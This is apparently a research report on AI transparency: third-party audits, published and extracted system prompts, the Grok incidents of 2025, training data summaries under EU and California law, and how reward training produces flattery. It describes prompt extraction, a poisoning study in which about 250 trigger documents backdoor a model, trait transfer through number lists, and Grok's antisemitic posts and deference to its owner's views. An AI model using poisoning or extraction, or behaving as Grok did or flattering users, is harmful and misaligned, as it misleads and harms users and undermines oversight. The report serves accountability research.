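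In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The law applies only if an employer's software replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and each employer decides whether its software does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

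Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results may also have decided the law did not apply to them, or stopped using the tool, so averaging the published audits would not show how biased hiring software is in New York.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement of its rules on hiring software in a December 2025 report. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline with complaints about hiring software, operators misdirected three quarters of them. The department would therefore have missed much of what the public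 tried to report.

### Faults the three systems share

In all three systems, the organization under review hired the reviewer and could influence what the public learned.

| | DSA audits | Facebook's privacy assessments | New York's hiring audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The platform | Facebook, with the FTC's approval | Usually the employer or the software's maker |
| What the auditor measured against | Often the platform's own definitions | Controls that Facebook had described | A ratio that the city defined, with no minimum |
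| How a problem could stay hidden | Disclaimers, or a new auditor | Narrow tests and redactions | The employer decides that the law does not apply |
| What followed a bad result | Recommendations that the platform could reject | Nothing until the FTC acted | No duty to stop using the tool |

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the client pays them, but letting a regulator choose the auditor would not be enough. The FTC approved PwC, and PwC still tested the wrong thing. A precise standard is not enough either, since New York had one and employers could decide that it did not apply to them. The DSA is harder for platforms to avoid, because the Commission decides which ones it covers. DSA audits are weak mainly because auditors may adopt the platform's definitions and decline to judge the most disputed obligations.

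The Commission could correct much of this without new legislation. Holznagel suggests that it treat an inadequate audit as the platform's breach of the DSA, question the qualifications of auditors who skip obligations, or revise its detailed rules for audits. Solarova and colleagues mention publicly funded audit bodies as a way to make auditors less dependent on their clients. The FTC already changed its approach to Facebook in a 2019 order that requires the assessor to gather and test evidence independently, forbids it to rely mainly on management's word, and lets the FTC remove it.

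## Published system prompts

Outsiders can test a published system prompt more directly than a platform's risk assessment, because anyone who can use the chatbot can see whether it behaves as instructed. A company can edit the prompt overnight, as OpenAI did to curb GPT-4o's flattery, so the prompt is worth checking when a chatbot's behavior suddenly changes. But the published text is often only part of what the model receives.

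### How software assembles a prompt

For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts, 32 from official sources and the rest from public collections of shared and leaked prompts. They sorted the contents into seven topics: the model's role, abilities, style, safety and legal limits, tools, values, and answer quality. Anthropic's official prompts averaged nearly 12,000 characters, and xAI's about 3,200.

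Anthropic's chatbot Claude starts with a core system prompt, to which the software seems to add blocks for the features a user has turned on, such as web search or memory of past chats. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that Claude Fable 5.1 could state rules for ending abusive conversations that were missing from its published prompt. When he asked where they came from, the reply described these extra blocks. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic's *System prompts* page supports it. The company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and keeps the versions for other chats private.

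Software developers who build on a company's model can't always see all the text it receives either. *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* describes a test from August 2025 in which Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers send text to a model from their own software. The model answered correctly, although he had not supplied the date. It did so again when he added his own system prompt, so OpenAI was inserting text that his prompt did not replace.

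### Who publishes prompts, and what they omit

Publication is mostly voluntary, though US federal purchasing rules now mention system prompts. Anthropic has published Claude's system prompts since August 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no other leading developer that disclosed the prompts of its own chat service. In April 2026 Willison, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major lab to do so. But SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, still had a public repository of Grok prompts on GitHub that August, though the prompts in it may not have been current.

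| Developer | What it publishes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core prompts for Claude's apps, with dated earlier versions | Prompts for chats with web search, tool descriptions, and the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork |
| xAI | Prompts for the Grok assistant and the Grok account on X | In July 2025, the instructions it blamed for antisemitic posts |
| OpenAI | Instructions for its coding tool, Codex | ChatGPT's prompts |
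| Google | Nothing for its most advanced systems, as of July 2025 | All of their prompts |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI | Model weights, so anyone who runs the model can write its prompt | Prompts for their own chat services, as of July 2025 |

A company can publish its prompts and still disclose little else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 14 points out of 100, tied for the lowest score among 13 companies.

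Anthropic's archive is useful because it keeps old versions. Willison built a tool that compares each prompt with the one before it. In September 2026 the tool showed a long new section in Fable 5.1's prompt that forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics or draw well-known characters. The section appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. The prompt includes a sample request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, along with a sample refusal. Willison sent Claude that request and got almost exactly the same refusal, which is good evidence that this part of the published text was in use.

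Deleted lines are harder to interpret. The same update dropped rules against encouraging users to keep talking, which were meant to prevent emotional dependence. Anthropic may have abandoned the rules, trained the model to follow them without being told, or moved them to an unpublished block. Readers can't tell which from the file.

Developers also use prompts to correct habits that a model picked up in training. In Opus 4.6's prompt, Anthropic told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly". It dropped this instruction for Opus 4.7, and Willison guessed that the new model no longer needed it, but the same instruction appeared in Fable 5.1's prompt. In April 2026, OpenAI's Codex instructions banned mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. A reader can guess that the model had been bringing up such creatures, but would have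 to look at its training to find out why.

### Grok and "white genocide"

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users in its own app and in public posts on X. In February 2025, users who asked to see its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee for the change and said the company had reversed it (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

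Grok's answers did not fully return to what they had been. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), in April tests Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some control on the output, but had no proof. A published prompt would have shown neither. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to disclose such controls as well.

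On May 14 Grok began bringing up the unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, taxes and a picture of a dog. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt early that morning. It restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, review all edits and monitor Grok around the clock.

Outsiders had spotted the behavior within hours, but they had no official record of the edit. The best substitute was a version of its instructions that Grok gave users. That version reportedly included an instruction to be skeptical of "mainstream narratives", which might also explain why Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll the next day.

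A public repository might not have helped even if it had existed by then. xAI updated its repository by hand, and an employee who secretly changes the live prompt has no reason to update the public copy.

### The wrong line in July

Outsiders had a chance to use the new repository less than two months later, when xAI added two instructions to Grok's public prompt over the July 4 weekend. One was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and the other was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. By the morning of July 8, Fortune (2025) was reporting that users blamed the new prompt for Grok's shift to the right. That day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

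| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 4–6 | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to the public prompt |
| July 7, 11 p.m. Pacific time | By xAI's later account, a code update brings back old instructions |
| July 8 | Grok posts antisemitic replies, and xAI pauses it that evening |
| July 9 | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line and launches a new model, Grok 4 |
| July 11 | xAI publishes its explanation and blames three other lines |
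| July 12 | xAI adds a reworded "politically incorrect" line to the public prompt |

xAI blamed the posts on three instructions that it called "deprecated", meaning that it had meant to stop using them. Willison had at first reasonably suspected the two new instructions, because they were recent and fitted the behavior. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three deprecated instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these instructions had been live for 16 hours, and that it had identified them by experimentally removing parts of the prompt.

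Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people had never appeared in the public repository. He corrected his guess after xAI published its explanation. If xAI is right, the repository had led outsiders to a plausible but incorrect cause.

The dates suggest that something besides the "politically incorrect" line was involved. The line had been in the public prompt for at least a day before the update that xAI blames. It was also in Grok 4's prompt on July 11, after xAI had deleted it from the older model's prompt. The line could still have contributed by making the old instructions more harmful.

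xAI's explanation is hard to check too, because outsiders don't have the code that brought the old instructions back. It fits the cases in which Grok echoed hateful posts, but Engadget notes that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any such prompting. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the prompt at all, because a small edit would not push other companies' models into Nazism. He may overstate how robust other models are, but a prompt can only bring out what training has left possible. A full explanation of the July posts would therefore have to cover Grok's training as well as its instructions.

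### Why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions

The prompt was more useful in another case that month. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying "Israel". Two other people got similar results, but in a third case Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

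Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran ordinary searches and compared arguments from both sides, which fits his guess.

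xAI confirmed this a few days later. It added a public instruction that answers should come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The Decoder (2025) also found a note in the prompt that a fix to the underlying model was on the way. Willison had used the prompt to rule out an explicit instruction, and this led him to the right explanation. It worked because Grok's prompt was easy to obtain and, as far as anyone could tell, complete.

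### Running a model with and without a line

An outsider who suspects that a particular line in a system prompt causes some behavior can test it by sending the model the same questions many times with the line and many times without it. If a chatbot praises a weak business plan in 70 of 100 runs with the line and 20 of 100 without it, the line is clearly responsible for much of the flattery. If the counts are 70 and 68, the flattery probably has another cause.

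This requires the same model without the company's product around it, usually through an API. If she can test only the app, she can't remove the line. The results point to different causes:

| Where the behavior appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| In the API only when the prompt includes the line | The line |
| In the API with or without the line | The model's training, or text the company adds to every API request |
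| In the app but not in the API, even with the full published prompt | Unpublished instructions, memory, search results, or a different version of the model |

*The New York Times* ran a test of this kind on Grok in 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put xAI's old system prompts into the API one at a time and asked 41 political questions from a survey by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose with the May 16 prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it said the left was associated with more violent incidents.

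By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). The newspaper also tested the version of Grok that businesses can buy, which runs without xAI's public prompts, and got much more neutral answers. These results are strong evidence that the prompts shifted Grok's politics and that xAI could not control the direction very precisely.

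Reporters could do this only because xAI had published dated prompts. The same method would have failed for the antisemitic posts of July 8, because the public prompt from that day lacked the lines xAI later blamed. An outsider could add those lines now, but she would also need the version of Grok running at the time and the posts it was answering.

She would have to vary the user as well. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users, identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk before asking a political question. Grok adapted its answers to the user even on subjects, such as gun control, on which the user had expressed no view. The audit also found that one product's treatment of different users changed between versions while its average political position stayed the same. A test with one neutral user would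 have missed that change.

### How much the position of a sentence matters

The same information can affect a model differently depending on where it appears. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They asked each model to describe all 50 groups and measured how much the negativity of each description varied with the user's stated group.

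The descriptions generally varied more when the information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335 on the researchers' measure, smaller for GPT-4o, at 0.127, and practically zero for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as helping to maintain economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message contained the same information.

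Position may not explain all of this, because the system prompts, unlike the users' messages, also told the models to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", which could easily have encouraged one-sided answers. Still, the experiment is a good reason to want to see the whole prompt, including anything a memory feature inserts about the user.

### Detecting a change nobody announced

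Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect prompt changes from a model's answers alone. They repeatedly asked a model the same open-ended questions to collect two batches of answers, used software to turn each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and compared the averages of the two batches. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffled answers between the batches many times and checked how often the difference was as large.

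One experiment used Grok 4's real system prompt and altered versions of it. The test flagged all 37 altered prompts and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons where the prompt had stayed the same. In another experiment, it caught 73 of 77 prompts that gave GPT-4o a religious slant, with one false alarm in 23 comparisons.

These results are impressive, but the researchers made the changes themselves and kept the model fixed. A company might retrain the model at the same time, and the test can't distinguish retraining from a new prompt. At the 5 percent threshold that Kröger and Barkett chose, a daily test would also raise about 18 false alarms in a year without changes, unless the tester corrected for the number of tests.

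A dated archive of prompts would make such alarms much more informative. If answers shift on a day with no published edit, either something other than the prompt changed or the archive is incomplete.

### Extraction as a check

The simplest way to check a published prompt is to ask the chatbot for its prompt, a technique called prompt extraction, and compare the two texts. Extraction often works. When OpenAI released a "study mode" for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for its instructions in several different ways and got the same text each time. An invented answer would probably have varied, so he concluded that the text was real.

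A model's behavior can provide a second check on the text of its system prompt. A prompt that another user extracted from GPT-5 set its "oververbosity", or level of detail, to 3 out of 10. When Willison asked the model about this setting in a separate conversation, its answer was about the same value, but he could not confirm the rest of the text.

Some companies instruct their models to refuse requests to reveal their system prompts. A refusal is also hard to interpret, as Willison found with Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time. A user reported that it wouldn't reveal its prompt, although Babuschkin had earlier written that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected. It then emerged that the website might have failed to display text with certain formatting. When another user did get a prompt out of the model, Willison thought it might have found the ordinary Grok 4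 prompt through a search, and he concluded that it was impossible to tell.

People also have to extract a prompt while it is in use. Nobody can ask today's Grok for the instructions it had on July 8, 2025. And a match with the extracted prompt shows only that the published text was present in one conversation, with one user's settings.

Willison suggested that xAI update its repository automatically whenever it changes a prompt. This would keep the public copy current, but it would not have revealed the July instructions if they came from a separate part of the code. A company could disclose such instructions by letting users download the exact text the model received in their own conversations, including tool descriptions and memory notes. Users could then compare copies, which would make a false or partial publication much easier to catch.

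### Imitation and misuse

Companies have two main reasons to keep prompts secret. A competitor could copy a carefully written prompt, and a malicious user who knows the safety instructions could look for ways around them. Neumann and colleagues, who collected the 1,309 prompts, accept that both concerns can be legitimate. The 109 users they surveyed overwhelmingly wanted prompts to be more transparent.

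Secrecy does not protect prompts very well. By July 2025, the most popular collection of extracted prompts on GitHub had about 66,000 stars, which work like bookmarks. A competitor or an attacker with some skill can often get the text, so secrecy mostly keeps it from ordinary users. A copied prompt is also worth less without the model it was written for.

The concern about misuse is stronger for instructions that work only if an attacker doesn't know them, such as a list of the exact phrases that trigger a filter. A company could withhold those and mark each omission. When Anthropic began publishing its prompts, ITPro reported that some in the industry warned that criminals could exploit them, but that the added threat was not significant. Anthropic has kept publishing them for more than two years, which suggests that it finds the risk acceptable, at least for the parts it discloses.

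## Training data summaries

When the system prompt does not explain a chatbot's behavior, outsiders need to know what data the model was trained on, but most leading developers keep that data secret. A training data summary is a public description of the sources and kinds of data, without the data itself. The European Union and California both require one, mainly to benefit copyright holders, consumers and people whose personal data was used to train a model.

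### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In July 2025 the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, published the required form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including training on feedback. How much a provider must disclose depends on where the data came from.

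| Kind of information | What the company must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A broad range for text, images, audio and video. For text, the top range is anything over 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | Exact sizes, and the share from each source |
| Public datasets | The name of each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type | The names of smaller datasets |
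| Licensed data | Whether it has licenses from rights holders, and for which types of data | Who the rights holders are |
| Other private data | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | All other names |
| Scraped websites | The crawler (the software that copies the pages), how it behaves, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains, and all individual pages |
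| User data | Whether it used people's conversations with the model or data from its other products | How much it used, and for what |
| Synthetic data, which AI models generate | The names of the models, if they are on the market | The data itself |

The Commission says it limited the detail in the summaries to protect trade secrets. Open Future had proposed precise figures on size and composition, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for using broad ranges instead.

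The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. It lists twelve items that developers must disclose, including the sources or owners of their datasets, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, whether they bought or licensed it, and when they collected it. They must also give the date they first used each dataset, which is not on the European form. Outsiders could compare that date with the date a model's behavior changed to help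 diagnose the change.

But the law asks only for a "high-level summary". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill originally required "a description" of the datasets, and that legislators weakened the wording after industry groups objected. They also let developers give the amount of data in general ranges.

The law sets no standard form for the summaries and names no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is harder than showing that a company trained on their work. Shen and colleagues point out that a frank summary could also give copyright owners evidence for a much more expensive lawsuit. A developer may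 therefore decide that a vague summary is cheaper.

### What developers have filed

The first Californian summaries were vague. OpenAI posted one short statement for all its systems, listing publicly available data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which together cover nearly every kind of data a developer could use. In a statement covering products from Search to YouTube to Gemini, Google says that datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which no one could disprove. Anthropic tried to address every item and gave some detail about how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues still found none of the three summaries specific enough to protect creators or personal data.

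In Europe, most large developers published no training data summaries until enforcement was close. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

Each of the five documents could score up to 242 points, grouped under transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it). The best summary covered Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative. It addressed every field, marked those that did not apply, and scored 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33 and 25 percent. In the field on the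 use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These scores measure how well a company filled in the form. The researchers could not inspect the training data, so a company that invented plausible answers could score well. A company can also score well while disclosing little. Bria AI got an A for usefulness partly because it said it had trained its image model only on licensed data, and the template asks almost nothing about licensed data.

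Enforcement produced many more summaries. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-5.2 July 30, 2026, three days before the AI Office could begin enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries by August 7. By early December, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one. The tracker's highest grades go mostly to small companies and public research projects. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI mostly get a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

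The lab's August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found that no company had listed the websites it scraped, although the template explicitly asks for them. Most companies that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did not say which version, so readers could not look up which pages it contained.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has the same gaps. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl. It lists kinds of website, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", instead of domains. OpenAI also added a third box, "Other", to the form's yes-or-no question about whether it has licenses from rights holders.

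Some answers are puzzling even to readers who can't see the data. OpenAI dates the material it crawled from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The date may refer to the age of the pages or to someone else's crawl. OpenAI also answered "no" when asked whether it had trained on users' interactions with the model, but listed ChatGPT conversations under its other products. It may have taken "the model" to mean only GPT-6 Astra, which was not yet on sale.

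The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and the AI Accountability Lab says it is investigating the summaries in particular.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued to block AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

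xAI's trade secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI says its datasets are valuable because competitors don't know about them. It argues that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too. xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that California never made clear what consumers would gain.

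The California legislature's committee on privacy and consumer protection supported the law, arguing that people can't make informed choices about AI products without knowing what data went into them. It considered the requirements modest. In court, the state declined to promise not to enforce the law against xAI, and PPC Land reports that this helped xAI establish its right to sue.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but xAI had to show a greater likelihood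 of success than that.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group, filed a brief on the state's side in July. The institute argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a ruling before the end of 2026.

The trade secret argument would be strong against a law that required a full list of datasets, but it is much weaker against one that accepts statements like those OpenAI and Google posted, from which a competitor could learn almost nothing. xAI has also published a European summary for Grok 4.5, on a form that asks for more detail than California does. The free speech argument looks weaker than X's earlier challenge to California's moderation reports, because whether a company bought a dataset is a question of fact,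 while what counts as hate speech is a matter of opinion.

### How outsiders could catch a false summary

A regulator can check a food label by buying the product and testing it. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration did this with a random sample and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. A chatbot's training data is harder to check by testing. Models learn from far more text than they will repeat, so a book may have been in a model's training data even if the model can't recite it.

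Website owners have the best chance of catching a false statement. If a company names its crawler, owners can look for its visits in their server logs, although a visit does not prove that the company trained on what it copied. Owners can also plant a unique, invented sentence on a page and later test whether a model completes it. If it does, the page or a copy of it was very probably in the training data, but a failure to complete the sentence is only weak evidence that the page was left out.

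The AI Office can demand corrections and impose fines, but according to the Commission's notice, it will not check whether particular works were used. Courts can go further. Shen and colleagues cite a case against OpenAI in which an American court let rights holders inspect the training data. An employee is probably more likely than any test of the model to reveal a false statement about a whole category of data, such as user conversations.

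### Whole categories and small causes

Even an accurate summary can explain only some of a model's behaviors, and it is most useful when the cause is a whole category of data. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, mentions Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, both spoken in parts of Poland. If Bielik writes Kashubian only in the style of an encyclopedia, those pages are a likely reason. OpenAI's summary says only that GPT-6 Astra's data has "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages, so a Maltese speaker who gets poor answers can't tell whether the model saw very little Maltese.

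The questions about user data are useful in the same limited way. If a company truthfully says that it did not train on conversations, a reader can rule them out as the source of a chatbot's flattery. A "yes" explains much less, because a company already training on user data would give the same answer before and after a change like OpenAI's in April 2025, which added users' thumbs-up clicks as a reward. Companies also have up to six months to update a summary unless the new data changes it materially, and OpenAI released and withdrew the changed model within days.

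Summaries reveal almost nothing about small sets of documents that can change a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on ordinary text mixed with a small number of documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt. The number was roughly the same for the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, and the largest, with 13 billion, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text.

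The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly as much text as three or four novels. The table compares that with the smallest public dataset a company would have to name, assuming for simplicity that all the company's training text came from public datasets. The right-hand column also assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model, which the researchers did not test.

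| | Largest model in the experiment | Model trained on 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All training text | 260 billion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
| The 250 documents | 420,000 tokens | 420,000 tokens |
| Their share of the text | 0.00016% | 0.0000042% |
| Smallest dataset the company must name (3%) | 7.8 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| How many times larger that dataset is | About 19,000 | About 700,000 |

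A list of the most-scraped domains would not help much either. Suppose a company scrapes a million websites and lists the top 100,000. If an attacker puts one document on each of 250 tiny sites, none of those sites will be on the list. If the attacker puts all 250 on a large site that hosts other people's text, the site will be on the list, but it would have been there without the attack.

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and the researchers designed the documents to cause it. A subtler habit, or one that a model picks up by accident, may need many more examples. But even a thousand times as many examples would fall far below the 3 percent threshold.

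### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some causes of a model's behavior would be hard to spot even for someone who could read all the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out everything but numbers and used the lists to train a copy of the original model without that instruction. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and about 60 percent afterward.

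Harmful traits spread in the same way. When the first model had learned to give malicious answers, a copy trained on its numbers sometimes gave them too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different underlying models. This suggests that the numbers carry a pattern that only a closely related model picks up, rather than a hidden message that a careful reader could find.

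When a model picks up a trait from lists of numbers that another model wrote, a good summary of the training data could be more helpful than the data. A reader of the lists would see only numbers, but she would know where to look for the trait if a summary named the model that wrote them. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, which makes this kind of transfer from those three models less likely but does not rule out a shared starting point. OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models", which it does not name. If any of those are closely related to GPT-6 Astra, readers can't know which traits to test for.

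### Searching open training data

A few developers publish their training data in full. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, does so for its OLMo models and has built a tool for searching the data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool looks for passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, which runs to trillions of tokens. Within seconds, it displays the documents that contain the longer and more unusual matches.

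A match proves that the passage was in the training data. This is strong evidence in a dispute over copying, and it can help a reader judge a factual claim by showing a possible source. But it does not prove that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against that inference. Suppose a model calls a weak business plan "a once-in-a-generation opportunity", and the tool finds the phrase in a marketing blog. Similar praise may appear in thousands of other training documents, or the model may have been trained on ratings that favored such praise. To show that the blog mattered, a researcher would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the praise became less common, which is expensive for a large model.

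The lack of a match does not rule out the training data as the source either, because a model can learn an idea from one document and express it in different words. Conversely, research that Shen and colleagues cite found that models can reproduce a passage word for word by combining fragments, even if the passage itself was not in their training data.

With open data, anyone who knew the trigger phrase could still find the 250 documents easily by searching for it, but others would have to guess what to search for. In the owl experiment, a search would turn up only lists of numbers. Full access therefore doesn't guarantee a diagnosis, but it lets outsiders test explanations that they could only guess at from a summary, as teams in blind audits have done with a model's training data.

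### Copyright, privacy and diagnosis

A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book can't find out from the word "fiction" in a summary's list of content types. The list of top domains would help a newspaper whose site is on it, if companies published the list. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had scraped Reddit users' comments. The AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summaries, so a rights holder with the same suspicion would still have to sue to find out.

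Summaries are somewhat more useful on privacy. A ChatGPT user can learn from OpenAI's summary that the company may train on her conversations, and she can follow a link to the settings where she can object. But she can't find out from it whether the training data includes an old blog post that mentions her illness.

Shen and colleagues conclude that both the novelist and the blogger need a way to find out whether a particular text is in the training data. A company could offer a lookup service without publishing the data, although someone with access to the data would have to verify the answers. The Commission recommends a limited version, in which companies tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular website, but leaves it voluntary.

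A lookup service would be less useful for diagnosis, because a researcher trying to explain a model's new behavior usually doesn't know which text to look up. She would learn more from each source's share of the training data and the date it was added. Those details wouldn't help the novelist much, and the European template doesn't require either of them.

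## Feedback guidelines and behavior specifications

Training on ratings of its responses strongly influences a chatbot's tone and limits. Some developers publish a behavior specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, that describes how their models should behave. They rarely publish their feedback guidelines, the instructions for the people or models that rate the responses.

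### How ratings become behavior

In the usual method, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one that better fits their guidelines. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices so that it can score any answer, then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. The chatbot may never receive the guidelines. It learns whatever patterns score well, including ones that nobody intended.

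Suppose the guidelines tell raters to choose the warmer of two answers when both seem accurate. The raters then compare two answers to each of 1,000 weak business plans, one praising the plan and the other criticizing it. Raters can't easily tell whether a plan will fail, so both answers seem accurate to them. The praise is warmer in 800 cases, so they choose it in those cases. They have followed the guidelines exactly, although the guidelines don't mention praise.

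In reward models, the gap between two answers' scores is commonly the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. The odds here are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1, so praise scores about 1.4 points more than criticism. In a common version of the last step, a setting called β (beta) limits how far the chatbot can move from its starting point, and training multiplies the odds of praise by 4^(1/β). If the chatbot originally praised one weak plan in five, its odds of praise were 1 to 4.

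| Setting | Odds of praise multiplied by | Weak plans that the chatbot praises |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | | 20% |
| β = 1 | 4 | 50% |
| β = 1/2 | 16 | 80% |
| β = 1/3 | 64 | 94% |

With the loosest limit, the chatbot praises weak plans more often than the raters chose praise. A reader of the guidelines would find a sensible preference for warmth but would have to infer this extra praise.

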